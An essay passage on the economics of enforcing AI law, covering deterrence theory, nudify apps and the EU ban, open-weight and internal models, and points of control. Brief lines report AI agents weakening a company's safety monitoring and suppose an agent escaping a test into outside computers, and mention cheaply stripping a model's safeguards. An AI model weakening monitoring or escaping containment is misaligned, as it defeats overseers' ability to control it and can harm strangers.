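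Insurance can make AI safer even when coverage limits are low. Before selling a policy, insurers often run simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which gives the developer a reason to reduce them. But simulations are much better at measuring common errors than at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses that private insurers won't. The effect on safety would depend on what the government charged. If it covered all losses above $10 billion for free, a developer that could otherwise have paid for a $100 billion disaster would bear only 10% of the harm. If it instead charged more to cover more dangerous models, the developer would still save money by making its models safer.

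## Uses that the law can hardly observe

Lawsuits and insurance make developers pay only for harm that someone can trace to them. Asya Bergal worried that people might use an unsafe technology because nobody is likely to catch them. Self-driving cars are fairly easy to monitor because the police can see them on public roads and read their number plates, but the police can't see what someone does with an AI model at home.

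### When a penalty deters

The standard account of this problem comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Suppose an offence brings someone an income of Y, counting pleasure as well as money, and a conviction costs them f. If the chance of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is

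p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U measures how much an income is worth to that person. For someone who cares only about the average result, the law deters an offence with a gain of g when

p × f > g

Suppose someone gains $50 from a forbidden use of AI and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of conviction. To deter them, the penalty must exceed $500,000. A $5,000 fine has an expected cost of only 50 cents.

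Even $500,000 may not be enough. Becker notes that people with experience of the courts think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, and would rather take a small chance of a huge loss than a certain loss equal to the average. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) also conclude in *Mapping AI Policy* that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so governments may gain more from better detection of AI offences than from higher penalties.

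### Why governments can't just raise the penalty

Detection costs money, and severe penalties look like a cheap substitute. If a government doubles a fine and halves the chance of conviction, the expected fine stays the same and the government needs fewer police and judges. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

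A larger fine can't make up for a low chance of conviction if the offender can't pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that a fine deters too little whenever the harm divided by the chance of conviction exceeds the offender's wealth. If a person has $20,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of conviction, the expected fine is at most $2. To offset a gain of $50, the chance would have to be 1 in 400, so the police would have to catch 25 times as many offenders.

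Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive. If someone dislikes a year in prison as much as losing $100,000, the sentence for this $50 offence would have to be more than five years. Few people would think that fair, especially as 9,999 other offenders would go free. A wrongful conviction would also do far more damage. And if minor offences carry the maximum sentence, an offender has nothing more to lose by committing a worse one.

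Governments therefore often look for a firm that makes the offence possible. If a million people use an illegal app once each, a 1 in 10,000 chance of conviction means 100 convictions. Closing the app would stop all of those uses, at least until people found another. The seller is also easier to find than its users, because it has to advertise and collect payments.

### Apps that make fake nude images

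"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. They have little value to society, and the people in the photos usually haven't consented to this. In a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, one in five said someone had made a fake nude of them while they were under 18, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Images cost as little as $1 each, and The Indian Express's *YouTube, X funnel millions of visits to AI deepfake ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) cites an estimate that some services together earn up to $36 million a year.

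The European Union's ban on such systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also forbids systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

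The ban also covers general image generators sold without reasonable measures to prevent these images, as well as systems whose purpose is to make them, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). It followed an outcry over Grok, the general-purpose chatbot on the social network X, which had briefly let people make sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blamed its users for their requests. But X could make one change to the chatbot instead of leaving the police to find each user.

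Becker's condition applies to the sellers too. A site that earns €3 million a year would lose money on average if it had a 10% chance each year of paying the full €35 million fine. But if its owner has hidden the money and regulators can collect only €500,000, the expected fine is €50,000 a year, and the site is still very profitable.

Regulators are also not ready. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that fifteen months after the deadline for appointing a national authority, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had none, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Victims can at least complain or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

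In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law focuses on publication, which other people can see and report. It does much less about a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it, or about the app that made it.

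### Whether anything has reduced their use

Nine of the ten nudify sites with the most EU visitors were still online on the first day of the EU ban. This comes from an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The Green politicians who campaigned for the ban summarised the analysis in a press release (Grüne, 2026). The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. Researchers tested them with an AI-generated photo, and all ten accepted it. Five produced a nude image for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

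One day is too short to judge a ban, but the analysis shows how much the sites depend on ordinary companies. All ten used Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up. Eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five took payments through services such as Visa, Mastercard, PayPal or Apple Pay. The European Commission has started to press some of these intermediaries. On the day the ban began, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

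Removing advertisements and links would probably have a limited effect at first. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) breaks down the visits to the ten largest sites:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly | 52.4% |
| Search engines | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

If every advertisement and social media link disappeared, the sites would lose about 6% of their visits. Removing the sites from search results as well would bring the loss to 31%. The long-term effect could be larger, because many people who now go directly to a site may first have found it through an advertisement or a video.

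Platforms' own promises have achieved little. Meta said in June 2025 that it would crack down on ads for nudify apps, but it ran more than 25,000 of them that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026). People also share nudify bots on the messaging service Telegram, where groups that are shut down reopen under the same name within hours, according to The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives*.

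Traffic figures show no clear fall either. Ten leading sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The ten sites in the 2026 analysis had 38 million visits worldwide, but the two lists may contain different sites, so the totals may not be comparable. Use might have grown faster without the laws and closures, so a better test would compare sites that lose their payment services with similar sites that keep them.

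Payment looks like the most promising target because most of these sites exist to make money. A site that loses its card payments can switch to cryptocurrency, but many casual customers won't use it. Someone who runs a downloaded image model at home, however, needs no website or payment service.

### Open-weight models: cheap, useful and impossible to recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it the way Waymo can recall its robotaxis or OpenAI could withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Once people have downloaded the model, they can change it, rename it and build it into other products, and nobody has a list of the copies.

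These models are also very useful. American companies widely use Chinese ones, according to House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), a November report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own computers.

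The House report finds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the small unit of text that companies charge for. At that extreme, a company that spends $3 million a year on an American model could pay $100,000 for the same number of tokens from a Chinese one. Even if the Chinese model needed three times as many tokens for the same work, the company would save 90%. Open-weight models also have attractions besides price, and Airbnb told the committees that they give it "full flexibility".

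The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

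Tom Uren is unconvinced by the report's claim that these models may have dangers that ordinary tests miss. He points out that any AI system could have such dangers, and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash, for instance, told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted. Uren thinks the bigger risk is that American companies come to depend on China because the United States offers no good alternative.

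The report's evidence about misuse is stronger. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The report also says that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, and it describes recent breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. That case shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether this attacker would have failed without one.

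How much danger a release adds depends on what attackers already have. If they can already download an equally capable model, another one makes little difference. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability adds much more. But regulators who compare each model only with the previous one may miss a large cumulative increase. If each of ten releases raises the harm from attacks by 5%, the total rise is 63%.

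The House proposals would do little about this danger. A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would end the savings some companies get from using them, but criminals could still download the same files. The national effort the chairmen propose to build American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China, but it would increase the danger from misuse if those models were more capable than the ones already available. A developer's best chance to reduce misuse is before release, when it can test the model or leave hazardous material out of the training data.

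### Models that only their developers use

AI companies use their strongest models themselves before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. While a model is used only inside the company, outsiders can't notice its faults the way ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery. When OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, the public found out because OpenAI chose to publish the cases.

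Curl and Rozenshtein use internal safety practices as an example of something regulators find hard to check, and say that enforcement in such cases depends on whistleblowers, audits or investigations. But an AI company is much easier to deter than a person at home, because regulators know where it is and it can pay a large fine. If a company gains $100 million by skipping safety work on an internal model and the fine is $1 billion, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it.

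Whistleblowers could expose violations that the law can hardly observe. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. Their decisions won't be independent, since employees who fear for their jobs will tend to stay silent together. This is a good reason to protect whistleblowers by law.

It is less clear which rules apply to these models. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. People disagree about whether this exemption still applies when an unreleased agent does a company's everyday work, or gets out of a test and into somebody else's computers.

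The exemption's wording gives some support for reading it broadly. A company that has never sold a model may not have put it on the market. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it to a user or using it oneself "in the Union", which may leave out an American company that uses a model only in California. Developers also need to study dangerous abilities before release, and some companies might run fewer safety tests if the full rules applied to every experiment.

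However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that writes code for a company's products is doing commercial work, whatever the company calls it. A narrow reading of the exemption makes more practical sense when an agent can reach outside systems, because it could harm strangers just as easily whether or not the model is on sale. But an agent that escapes from a closed test was never meant to be in the real world, so the law's wording may not cover this accident, even though it is the one that most needs a rule. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the duties on what a model can do and reach instead of on whether anyone can buy it.

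### Where the law can act

A government can step in at several points between the manufacture of a computer chip and the harm someone does with AI. Acting earlier usually affects a larger number of harmless uses.

| Point of control | Value lost | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | High, since all large models need them | Foreign suppliers, more efficient models |
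| Training | High for limits on size, low for leaving out narrow hazardous data | Further training, developers abroad |
| Release | High for a general model, almost none for a nudify app | Developers abroad, leaked copies |
| Hosting and app stores | Low | New web addresses, private groups |
| Payment | Low, though payment firms may also drop lawful adult businesses | Cryptocurrency, free tools |
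| Synthetic DNA | Low, mostly delays to legitimate orders | Suppliers that don't check |

Chips are the easiest of these to control. Nvidia designs 80–95% of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines for printing them. Large training runs also need data centres that use a lot of power, some of which are visible from satellites. A regulator can therefore find a big training run without the developer's help. But chip controls can't distinguish a medical researcher from an attacker, and they don't affect a small model that someone has already downloaded.

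It matters a lot where controls are applied, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a general image model is worth $1 billion a year to its users, and some of them use it to make fake nudes that do $50 million of harm. A filter that blocks 80% of these images also blocks some harmless ones, at a cost of $5 million.

| Measure | Value lost | Harm prevented if nobody switches to another tool | Harm prevented if 70% switch |
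|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the image model | $1 billion | $50 million | $15 million |
| Require the filter | $5 million | $40 million | $12 million |
| Close a nudify site that does the same harm | Almost none | $50 million | $15 million |

The filter and the closure are worthwhile even if most people who want fake nudes go elsewhere, but the ban on the image model is never worthwhile. Governments should therefore act against nudify sites, their hosts and their payment services, and require general image generators to have filters.

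Biology also offers a good opportunity for control at a late stage, because someone who wants to make a virus needs physical materials as well as information. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check orders for dangerous sequences, which affects far fewer people than restricting what every user can ask an AI about biology. Computer attacks offer no similar opportunity, because an attacker with a downloaded model needs only a computer and an internet connection. Governments have to rely more on testing models before release and repairing software faster to protect against these attacks.

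### The case against acting early

Early rules burden every user to stop a few. If one use in 10,000 is harmful and a rule costs users $1 per use in money or inconvenience, society pays $10,000 for each harmful use, even if the rule stops all of them. That is far more than the rule saves when the typical harm is a $500 fraud. On a nudify site, where nearly every use is harmful, a similar rule would cost only about $1 for each harmful use.

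In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object to rules for general models on related grounds. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and each use has different dangers. A rule for the whole model has to rely on something all the uses share, such as the amount of computing used in training, which is a poor indicator of any of the harms. Wang and colleagues recommend rules for particular uses, and rules that cover everyone involved in a harm, not just the AI developer.

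Early controls can also weaken themselves. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that American limits on chip exports may have pushed DeepSeek to find ways to train good models with less computing power. If so, the limits helped make computing power a less useful point of control. Rules that bind only the careful companies can send customers to less careful ones.

These objections are strong when the harm is modest and repairable, but much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose people use a model a billion times and one of those uses would start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion. A rule that costs $1 per use would cost $1 billion in total, so it is worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of preventing the pandemic. But it is hard to know whether the billion uses include such a use, because nobody can watch them all and the first clear evidence might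 be the pandemic itself.
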